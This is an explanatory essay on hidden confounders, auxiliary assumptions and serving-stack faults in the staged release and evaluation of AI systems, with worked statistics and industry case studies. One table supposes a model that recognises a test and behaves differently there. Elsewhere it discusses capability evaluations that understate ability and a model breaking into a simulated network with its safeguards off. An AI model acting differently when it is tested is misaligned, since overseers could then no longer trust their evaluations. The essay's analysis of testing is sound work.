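# Unmeasured confounders in the staged deployment of AI systems

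## What are unmeasured confounders and staged deployments?

In a staged deployment, a team releases a system to successively larger or more varied groups of people and decides after each stage whether to continue, hold or withdraw. Companies that build AI systems release new versions this way because a fault at an early stage reaches few people, and because each stage yields measurements, such as how often the new version fails and whether its users come back. An unmeasured confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both which version a person uses and the outcome. A team can compare two versions on millions of conversations and still credit the new version with successes that are due to differences in who uses it, if those differences were not recorded.

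The problem is much older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from medicine. In a hypothetical example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people already at risk of heart problems. People who take aspirin could then die 1.5 times as often as people who don't, and a doctor who relied on the raw figures would withhold a drug that works.

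### The comparison a release team wants

The situation can be drawn as a diagram with three points, where A is the version someone uses, Y is the outcome (say, whether the task failed) and U is the hidden factor. The arrow from A to Y represents the effect of the version, which the team wants to know. Two more arrows run from U, one to A and one to Y. Version and outcome are therefore associated both through the direct effect and through U, and a raw comparison of failure rates mixes the two.

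Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, draw a fuller diagram of this kind for users who choose among language models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries higher. In coding, a repository's difficulty may affect both which assistant a programmer chooses and whether the resulting patch works.

What the team would like to know is the outcome if the same users had received the other version. Every user has two potential outcomes, one under each version, and the effect of the switch is the average difference between them:

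effect = average of (Y under new − Y under old), over the same users

We can observe only one of the two outcomes for a given user on a given task. The raw comparison therefore uses different people for each outcome, comparing Y under new among those who took the new version with Y under old among those who did not. This comparison gives the effect only if the two groups are exchangeable, Hernán and Robins's term for groups that would have shown the same results if they had swapped versions.

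*On the definition of a confounder* (2013) defines a confounder as a factor that is in place before the exposure (here, the new version) and belongs to some minimal set of factors whose control removes the distortion completely. The first condition matters because adjusting for everything that correlates with both version and outcome can hide some of the new version's effect. Suppose the new version gives longer answers, and longer answers cause more errors. Answer length then correlates with both version and failure, but it is one of the ways the new version causes errors, so a team that compares only answers of equal length will adjust some of that harm away. A factor that can only reduce the distortion is a "surrogate confounder". Account age, used as a stand-in for a user's skill, would usually be a surrogate confounder.

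### Neighbouring problems

An effect modifier is a factor that changes how well a system works, whether or not it influences who gets the system. For example, a new coding assistant might help people who write Python but not people who write Fortran, even if access were assigned at random. In the diagram, an effect modifier must have an arrow into Y but does not need one into A. On its own, it does not bias the comparison among the people tested, but it can make the result inaccurate for other people.

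Selection bias arises when the people, tasks or events observed differ from those the claim is about. A team that surveys only users who are still active after a month will miss those who left because of the new version.

Measurement error is a difference between what happened and what was recorded, as when an automated grader marks a confident wrong answer as a success. Purely random error in recording what users were exposed to tends to shrink the estimated effect of that exposure. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) found this using synthetic data with a known true effect. Noisy estimates of how users divided their time among tasks cut the estimated effect by 12 to 19%.

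Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use, as when a hospital applies a model tested on adults to children. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but two patients with the same recorded features still face the same risk. Under outcome shift, two such patients can face different risks, because something outside the record affects the risk and is more common in one group than in the other.

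Writers on AI often call all of these confounders. Pfohl and colleagues use the word for a feature whose distribution differs between subgroups of patients, although nobody assigns patients to a subgroup the way a company assigns users to a version. "Hidden factor" is a safer general term for any unrecorded feature of deployment that distorts a result. The narrower terms are still useful because the problems have different remedies. Random assignment removes confounding, for example, but doesn't fix a bad grader. One factor can also play two roles, as expertise does in the following case.

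### A worse version that looks better

In this example with invented numbers, a company offers a new version of its assistant to volunteers. Experts fail at 2% of their tasks with the old version and 3% with the new one. Novices fail at 10% with the old version and 12% with the new one, so the new version is worse for both groups. But experts are quicker to volunteer, and they make up 80% of the new version's users and 20% of the old version's.

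| | Failures among experts | Failures among novices | Experts' share of users | Pooled failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 10% | 20% | 8.4% |
| New version, volunteers | 3% | 12% | 80% | 4.8% |
| New version, reweighted | 3% | 12% | 20% | 10.2% |

Per thousand tasks, the old version fails on 4 of 200 expert tasks and 80 of 800 novice tasks, or 84 in total. Among the volunteers, the new version fails on 24 of 800 expert tasks and 24 of 200 novice tasks, or 48 in total. On the dashboard, the new version appears to have cut failures by more than 40%.

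This is Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. It also appeared in early Covid-19 data, where the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall but lower in Italy within every age group. The reversal is possible because each overall rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and the two averages use different weights.

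For the sign to flip, the dividing factor must be linked to both the version and the outcome. If both versions had the same share of experts, the weights would be identical and no reversal could occur. The subgroup rates must also overlap, as they do here, since experts on the new version (3%) fail less often than novices on the old one (10%). Full reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put their frequency at no more than about 3%, but that figure depends on assumptions about how the data arise, and volunteers in a rollout are not a random sample. A distortion can also mislead without reversing the sign. If 40% of the volunteers had been experts, the new version's pooled rate would have been 8.4%, the same as the old one's, and the company would have concluded that the switch made no difference.

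The repair is to reweight. The company takes the new version's failure rate within each group and averages those rates using the shares in the population it cares about, here the 20% experts among existing users:

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.2%

Statisticians call this standardisation. The standardised failure rate is 1.8 percentage points higher than the old version's 8.4%, and this difference is the harm of switching. The new version appeared to be 3.6 points better because the change in users lowered its observed failure rate by 5.4 points, more than offsetting the harm. The size of the harm also depends on the target population. Among users who are 80% expert, the old version would fail 3.6% of the time and the new one 4.8%, a harm of 1.2 points. Expertise is therefore an effect modifier as well as a confounder.

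Reweighting works only if some novices tried the new version, because otherwise there is no 12% to put into the sum. The people who volunteered must also resemble those in the same group who did not. If the novices who volunteered were unusually patient, the 12% is too low.

Above all, someone has to have recorded who was an expert. Without that column the company has two numbers, 8.4% and 4.8%, and they fit the story above. They fit equally well a world in which expertise makes no difference and the new version fails 4.8% of the time for everybody, in which case the company should ship it at once. Suppose a survey later reveals that 80% of the volunteers were experts, but nobody can match the answers to the failures. Perhaps all the failures came from experts, who would then fail 6% of the time, and the reweighted rate is 1.2%. Perhaps they all came from novices, who would then fail 24%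 of the time, and it is 19.2%. The old version's 8.4% lies between the two. Another million conversations would pin down the 4.8% more precisely and leave that range where it is. (Outside assumptions about how strong a hidden factor could be will narrow it.)

Real usage has the same features in milder form. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users in a sample from February 2026. The long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They also brought different work, with fewer personal questions and more tasks that require education. The gap was about 3 points when comparing the two groups within the same narrow task, and about 4 after adding controls for model, type of use and country. Users also chose models to suit the task. Among paying users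 of the Claude website, who can pick any model class, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, the most capable class, compared with 45% of educational tasks. The kind of user and the kind of task therefore bear on the choice of model and on success, so both arrows out of U are present.

The cause of the remaining 4 points is unclear. People may learn to use the system better, or early adopters may differ from later users. Anthropic notes that the data exclude people who signed up long ago and then quit, which is selection bias. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, which leaves room for measurement error.

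### The stages, and what changes between them

Companies differ in how many stages they use and in what order. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* describes one sequence, for the models behind a coding tool. The team that builds the tool gets a new model first, along with interested colleagues, followed by all staff and then all users. GitLab can keep selected customers off the new model. A fuller list of the usual stages follows.

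| Stage | Who gets the new version | How they differ from later users |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | The builders, then other employees | They know the product and have a direct line to its makers |
| Invited testers | Volunteers and beta customers | They are keener, often more skilled, and expect faults |
| Canary release | A small share of traffic, watched for faults before the rest follows | Very little if chance picks the share, a good deal if the company picks a low-risk group |
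| A/B test | Users whom chance assigns to one of two versions running at the same time | The two groups differ only by chance |
| One region or site | A country, a city or a hospital | Language, equipment, rules and local habits |
| General release | Everyone | Nobody is left on the old version for comparison |

As the number of users grows from row to row, their skill, patience and tasks also change. GitLab's guide recommends the first step because the builders know the current models better and can compare the new one with them. This makes them good critics but unrepresentative users. Failures also come to light differently, since an employee files a report in an internal channel, while a customer may leave without reporting anything. More traffic puts more load on the servers, and GitLab uses the staff stage partly to find out whether it needs a larger request quota. Engineers may also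 change settings between stages, so the version being tested is no longer quite the same.

The timing of a launch can also introduce confounders. Tribbia, who works at Google, notes that a new model's launch can coincide with marketing campaigns, press coverage, customers hearing of the update, and seasonal swings in demand. If everyone switches on the same day, it is hard to separate the effects of these events from those of the new model, because no group remains on the old one for comparison. Companies could hold some users back, but many are unwilling to bear the cost of running two versions or to withhold the better one.

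A canary and an A/B test both split traffic, but they inform different decisions. FeatBit's *From 5% Canary to 50% A/B to 100% Rollout*, a software vendor's guide, treats the canary as a check on whether a change is safe enough to keep running and the A/B test as a check on whether it is enough of an improvement to adopt widely. A canary confined to internal users, beta customers or a single region can catch a crash, but comparing its failure rate with everyone else's has the same problems as the comparison with volunteers above.

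Later stages can also include people who were missing from earlier ones. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points to medicine, where staged testing comes before release and doctors and patients report side effects afterwards. Such reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and the finding led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

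### Why random assignment works

In an A/B test, a random number decides which version each user gets. Nothing about the user can influence that number, including expertise, patience, employer, mood and factors that nobody has thought of, so there is no longer an arrow from U to A. U still affects the outcome, but on average it does so equally in both groups, so its effect cancels out when we take the difference between them.

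Hernán and Robins illustrate this with a trial in which a coin toss sorts people into two groups, but the assistants misread their instructions and treat the wrong group. If the trial were very large, the result would be the same, because only the coin toss distinguished the groups. The observed rate in each group can therefore be used as the rate the whole population would have had if everyone had been treated as that group was.

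The qualifier "on average" matters in small tests. A test that randomly draws a thousand users for each version from a population that is 20% expert will have about 200 experts on each side, usually between 175 and 225. An imbalance of 25 experts changes the failure rate by roughly 0.2 percentage points. With twenty users on each side, a side could easily have anywhere from one to seven experts, and having three more or fewer than the expected four changes the rate by more than a percentage point, which is most of the true difference between the versions. A larger test reduces this kind of error but not the confounding in the volunteer data.

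The odds of getting the new version need not be equal for everyone. A company might give it to half its business customers and a tenth of its free users. Comparing the pooled rates would then be misleading, as it was with the volunteers. But the company set the odds and knows who is in which group, so it can compare versions within each group and average the results, weighted by group size.

Jin and Syrgkanis study logs in which users chose their own model. They show that in this setting only a randomised experiment provides unconfounded outcomes, and no quantity of logged conversations can replace it. The logs can only add precision to an estimate that the experiment has already made valid. Jin and Syrgkanis add that such experiments stay small in practice because overriding people's choice of model is costly and disruptive.

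Random assignment also doesn't ensure that the people in a test represent all users. If the company had randomly assigned the two versions among its volunteers only, it would have correctly found that the new version was 1.2 points worse for them, but it would have underestimated the harm to ordinary users, for whom the new version was 1.8 points worse.

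## Why does an evaluation never test the model alone?

Random assignment makes two groups of users comparable, but each group uses a whole system, which includes a model, the machines and settings that run it, and some way of noticing failures. If complaints jump after a release, any of these could be the cause. A company therefore needs auxiliary assumptions, which are claims about the test that must hold for its result to support a conclusion about the model.

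### Duhem's argument

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A hypothesis H rarely predicts anything on its own. To derive a prediction O from it, a physicist also needs assumptions A1 to An about the instruments, the materials and the rest of physics. The reasoning then runs:

If H, A1, A2, …, and An are all true, O will happen. O does not happen, so at least one of them is false.

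The failed prediction refutes the conjunction, but logic alone does not pick out the false member.

One of Duhem's examples was Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in water. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many physicists concluded that light does not consist of particles. Duhem objected that the prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about the forces between those particles and matter, so someone could have kept the particles and changed the forces. (Physicists did return to particles of light in the twentieth century, in a theory very unlike Newton's.) Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is at fault from the symptoms of the whole body and can't examine each piece separately as a watchmaker can.

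Suppose a company predicts that complaints will stay low after launch because it believes its model is safe. That prediction also depends on users asking for roughly what the testers asked for, on the servers running the model correctly, and on people complaining about the same things as before. If complaints jump, either the model is unsafe or at least one of these other conditions failed.

A passed test has the same weakness. If a model is dangerous and the test is good enough to expose the danger, the model will fail. So if the model passes, then by Duhem's reasoning either it is not dangerous or the test was not good enough.

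An evaluation can greatly understate a model's ability because of how the test is set up. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) describes one case. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The original score had understated the model's ability by a factor of 14 or more.

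Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with better scaffolding or further training. This is a problem for safety testing, where a good result is usually the model failing to do something harmful. Generalising from a success also requires assumptions. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but the problems real attackers work on are not drawn from it.

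### The assumptions behind "safe to release"

Developers could at least write their assumptions down. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require this. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and mainly covers tests for catastrophic abilities such as hacking or designing biological weapons. In such a test, evaluators think of ways the model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks that require the same abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

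That inference requires the first three assumptions in the table below. The other four concern the release itself and apply to any claim that test results will carry over to real use.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm | An attacker, or the model, finds another way |
| A model that could do the harm could also do the stand-in task | There is a route to the harm that doesn't need the tested skill |
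| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Better scaffolding or extra training would have raised the score |
| Users and their tasks resemble those in the test | Novices arrive after a trial with experts |
| The released system runs as the tested one did | Someone changes a setting, or a server develops a fault |
| Graders and logs catch the failures that matter | Users leave without complaining |
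| The model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere | It recognises the test and acts differently |

In the second row, failure on the stand-in task counts as reassurance only if success on it is necessary for the real harm. It is not enough that the two usually occur together.

How far anyone can justify the first three depends on the threat. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, the evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at finding dangerous uses. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training and fine-tuning it for the harmful task, while the public gets only monitored access. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model. If the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own initiative, evaluators instead have to find something close to the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could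 show that they had done so.

Companies also use tests of today's model to judge whether the next one will be safe to build. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach. Three apply the assumptions above to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the dangerous ability requires the precursor, that the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it, that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. The assumption about the gap is perhaps the weakest, because a single improvement in training could produce both abilities at once.

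Under the proposal, a developer would publish its assumptions and its reasons for each, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and outside experts would review them. Evaluators could still run and learn from tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but a developer could not use those tests to argue that a system is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart would also stop development of high-risk systems when the justifications are inadequate. They say nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a strict version of this rule would stop a lot of work, and many people who want better testing would oppose it. The disclosure requirement doesn't depend on this rule, because even someone who thinks development should continue needs to know the assumptions to judge how reassuring a passed test is.

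### How much blame the model deserves

Duhem's argument shows that a bad result can be due to the model or to the assumptions, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame, which probabilities can do. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its model is safe (H) and, independently, a 0.8 chance that its test conditions matched those of deployment (A). After launch, complaints spike. If the model is safe, the chance of a spike was 0.05 if the test matched deployment and 0.6 if it didn't, perhaps because users brought work that nobody had prepared the model for.

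| Model | Test | Probability before launch | Chance of a spike | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Matched deployment | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Safe | Did not match | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.084 |
| Unsafe | Matched deployment | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| Unsafe | Did not match | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.048 |

The last column adds up to 0.328, the overall chance of a spike. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each hypothesis is its share of that total:

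P(safe, given a spike) = (0.028 + 0.084) / 0.328 = 0.34

P(matched, given a spike) = (0.028 + 0.168) / 0.328 = 0.60

The company should now think the model is probably unsafe, but it should also be less sure of its test. Three quarters of the remaining probability that the model is safe comes from the second row, in which the test did not match.

Now suppose that the company had compared its test with real traffic before the launch and had raised its confidence in the match from 0.8 to 0.99. The probability that the model is safe would then fall to 0.16 after the same spike in complaints. The spike is much stronger evidence in this case because the company has largely ruled out the other explanation, that the test didn't match real traffic. It is more than 12 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, compared with 4.5 times without the check.

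If the check had shown that the test did not match deployment, the spike in complaints would have lowered the probability of safety only from 0.7 to 0.64, because complaints would then have been likely whether or not the model was safe.

The company can also check after the spike. Its estimate would then fall from 0.34 to 0.14 if it found that the test had matched, or rise to 0.64 if it found that the test hadn't. Waiting is risky because people tend to look for faults in a test when they dislike its result. A company that investigates every bad launch and no good ones will excuse some models that were at fault and never discover which good results came from a faulty test.

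Checking the match helps much less when complaints don't spike after launch. The probability that the model is safe then rises to 0.875 without the check and 0.881 with it. In this example, an unsafe model has a 30% chance of causing no spike even when the test matched, so complaints are a poor way to detect harm, and this limits how much the check can add. The company would learn more by finding a better way to detect harm.

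All this assumes that H and A are independent. But a company that rushes its testing may also have rushed its training, in which case finding that the test was sloppy is a reason to doubt the model.

### Testing the assumptions separately

The main reply to Duhem is that scientists can often test an auxiliary assumption without relying on the hypothesis in question, as they did in the search for the Higgs boson. In 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a new particle after finding, among other signs, more pairs of photons at a certain energy than known processes would produce. Their conclusion assumed that the detectors measured energy correctly and that the physicists knew how many pairs to expect without a Higgs.

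The physicists could check both assumptions without presuming that the Higgs boson existed. They could calibrate their detectors on the Z boson, whose mass earlier experiments had measured precisely. They could estimate the ordinary number of photon pairs from the data at energies on either side of the excess. The two teams also used detectors of different designs, so a flaw in one was unlikely to appear in the other.

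The checks have assumptions of their own, so they do not refute Duhem's logic. But a physicist who wants to blame the detector has to explain why the same detector measures the Z boson's mass correctly. Duhem accepted that physicists choose sensibly between hypotheses, and he attributed this to "good sense" rather than logic. Separate tests give physicists evidence to use in making that judgment. This is harder for AI systems because the checks go out of date. Unlike the mass of the Z boson, a product's users and settings can change between one stage of a release and the next.

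### One model, two scores

In July 2026 OpenAI checked an auxiliary assumption of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. The scores could mean that the model was worse at unfamiliar problems than it had seemed, or that something was wrong with the harness, the program that connects a model to the games.

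GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness because, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from step to step, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

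OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it, called the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. Both points are right. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the harness, but anyone can repeat its test, which changed two settings, and ARC Prize went on to test later models both ways.

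ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9% in a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

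| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Within each column the newer model scores higher, by 7.6 points in the standard harness and by 0.1 in the adapter harness, where there was almost no room left to improve. Comparing the old model's standard score with the new model's adapter score would show a gain of 37 points, while comparing the old model's adapter score with the new model's standard score would show a loss of nearly 30. A reader who doesn't know which harness produced which score can't tell whether the new model is much better, slightly better or worse.

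The harness also changes the effect of other settings. Users can choose how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra does before it acts. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort. Two teams that each used only one of these setups would therefore disagree about how much extra reasoning helps.

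ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The standard score compares models through the same minimal interface, and the second measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Neither is the model's true ability. A researcher ranking companies' models would want the standard score, while a customer who will use OpenAI's own tools would want the second. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels.

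### From a result to a claim

People who design exams have long dealt with the same problem. A mathematics score may be good evidence that a student knows algebra and poor evidence that the student will make a good engineer. In the argument-based approach to validity, which the American testing specialist Michael Kane did much to develop, a test is therefore not valid or invalid in itself. What needs validating is a particular conclusion drawn from the score. The work has four steps:

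1. State the inference from the result to the conclusion.
2. State the conditions under which the inference would be sound.
3. Gather evidence on each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a test that shows how much the last step can matter. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to find out whether a model could break in without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

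The test result alone doesn't show that anyone with access to GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into a well-defended company. That conclusion also requires that the simulated network resemble a real one, that the public model behave like the tested one, that real defenders do no better than the simulated ones, and that the attacker start from a realistic position.

The evidence on the network is fairly good. The institute spent five months on it with a security firm, SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no weak path for models to find. The other conditions did not hold. The institute tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off, and it says the results do not reflect public use. No security team was watching the network. The institute also reported that a setup error had given the models extra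 access at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start.

How much these departures matter depends on the claim. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring what the model can do, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart give, but it gives a misleading picture of what a member of the public could do with it. The setup error weakens both claims, because nobody intended it and its effect is hard to estimate. If all three models had the same extra access, that access alone cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It could still have helped the stronger models more if they alone knew how to use it. Repeating the runs with the access corrected would test this directly.

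The results support the conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and some unintended initial access, can reliably take over a hardened simulated network with no active defenders, using a route that nobody deliberately built into it. This conclusion is much narrower than the tempting one, but the capability is still a striking advance on April 2026, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

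## How can faults in hardware and software look like a worse model?

An AI system's answers depend on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and on the serving stack, which is everything between the user and those weights. The stack includes hardware, compilers, routing, caching, settings and the system prompt (standing instructions that a company adds to each conversation). A fault in any of these can make answers worse while the weights stay the same. Users see little besides the model's name, so the fault can look like a worse model.

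Anthropic has published two investigations of such faults, one in September 2025 and one in April 2026. Both times, users had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse. Its answers had become worse, but the cause was in the serving stack.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells it through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints of August and September 2025 to misrouted requests, corrupted output and a compiler error.

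On 5 August, a routing error began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. Those requests got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted more short requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

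Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so once a server had answered someone, it usually got their follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had long conversations with the wrong server while others never reached it, and their honest accounts of Sonnet 4 contradicted each other.

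The corrupted output began on 25 August because of a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The compiler error was the hardest to find. A model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and software then picks one at random from the likeliest. On TPUs the model is spread over many chips, so finding the likeliest tokens means comparing results across chips. To save time, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the top candidates quickly and is supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely ones. The trouble developed in four steps:

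1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Steps that should have agreed on the top token sometimes disagreed.
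3. On 26 August 2025 they released code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been masking a separate error. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), approximate top-k returned completely wrong candidates, and without the workaround these began to reach users.

The error depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the error on Haiku 3.5, its small model, and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to an exact top-k calculation, accepting a slight loss of efficiency.

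### What differences between platforms reveal

All three platforms offered the same Claude models, but the faults did not affect them equally.

| | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Corrupted output | Yes | No | No |
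| Top-k error | Yes | No | No |

If Sonnet 4 had become worse, customers on all three platforms should have noticed at about the same time. The peak rate was almost 90 times higher on Anthropic's own service than on Bedrock, which suggests a cause the platforms did not share, such as routing. The other two rows narrow the search to changes that Anthropic had made only on its own TPU servers. Similarly, the top-k code gave correct results on ordinary processors but wrong ones on TPUs, which ruled out an error in the code's logic and suggested a problem with how it ran on the chip.

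If Anthropic had compared platforms by complaints instead of misrouted requests, the difference might have reflected their customers, since a company running an automated system on Bedrock may complain less than a programmer who reads every answer. Routing records don't have that problem, but engineers could count misrouted requests only after they knew about the misrouting. Before that, they had reports from different platforms, models and dates that, Anthropic says, "looked like random, inconsistent degradation".

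Finding one real cause does not rule out others. In August, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to an update of its inference stack, the software that runs the model. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The dates match those of the corrupted output, but misrouting and the top-k error were still affecting other requests.

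### Why the tests missed a real decline

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it had released changes to small canary groups first. Simple arithmetic explains much of why these failed. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy by 20 points on the requests it affects, from 80% to 60%. The fall in the overall average is the share of requests affected times the loss on each:

0.8% × 20 points = 0.16 points

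16% × 20 points = 3.2 points

Now suppose the company checks quality with 1,000 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

The 0.16-point fall is an eighth of the standard error. The company would need about 250,000 questions for this fall to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The 3.2-point fall from a known baseline of 80% is about 2.5 standard errors, so the test might have detected it, but only if someone had run it close to the worst hour.

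A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would also be hard to detect in a canary group. Among 10,000 requests, it would reach 80 and cause about 16 extra failures. The group would have about 2,000 failures without the fault, and that number varies by about 40 from one group to another by chance.

Coding tests can be noisier still, because an agent takes many steps and an early difference can change everything after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software problems. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a 3.2-point decline could easily go undetected.

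One way to reduce the noise is to give both versions the same questions and compare their answers one by one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test sets aside questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, since these don't show which version is better. Only one version got each of the remaining questions right, and if the two are equally good, those questions should split roughly evenly between them, as coin tosses would. If clearly more of them were answered correctly by the old version, that is evidence of a decline.

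With 1,000 questions and disagreement on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 if the two scores are treated as independent. Across several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%. But detecting a 0.16-point drop with 10% disagreement would take more than 150,000 questions.

Testing each type of server separately is far more effective. In the invented example, the loss on the wrong servers is the full 20 points. Sending a hundred questions to those servers and a hundred to the right ones would show a gap of about three standard errors. The decline is hard to see in the average because 99.2% of the requests in it are fine, so the most useful information is which server answered each request.

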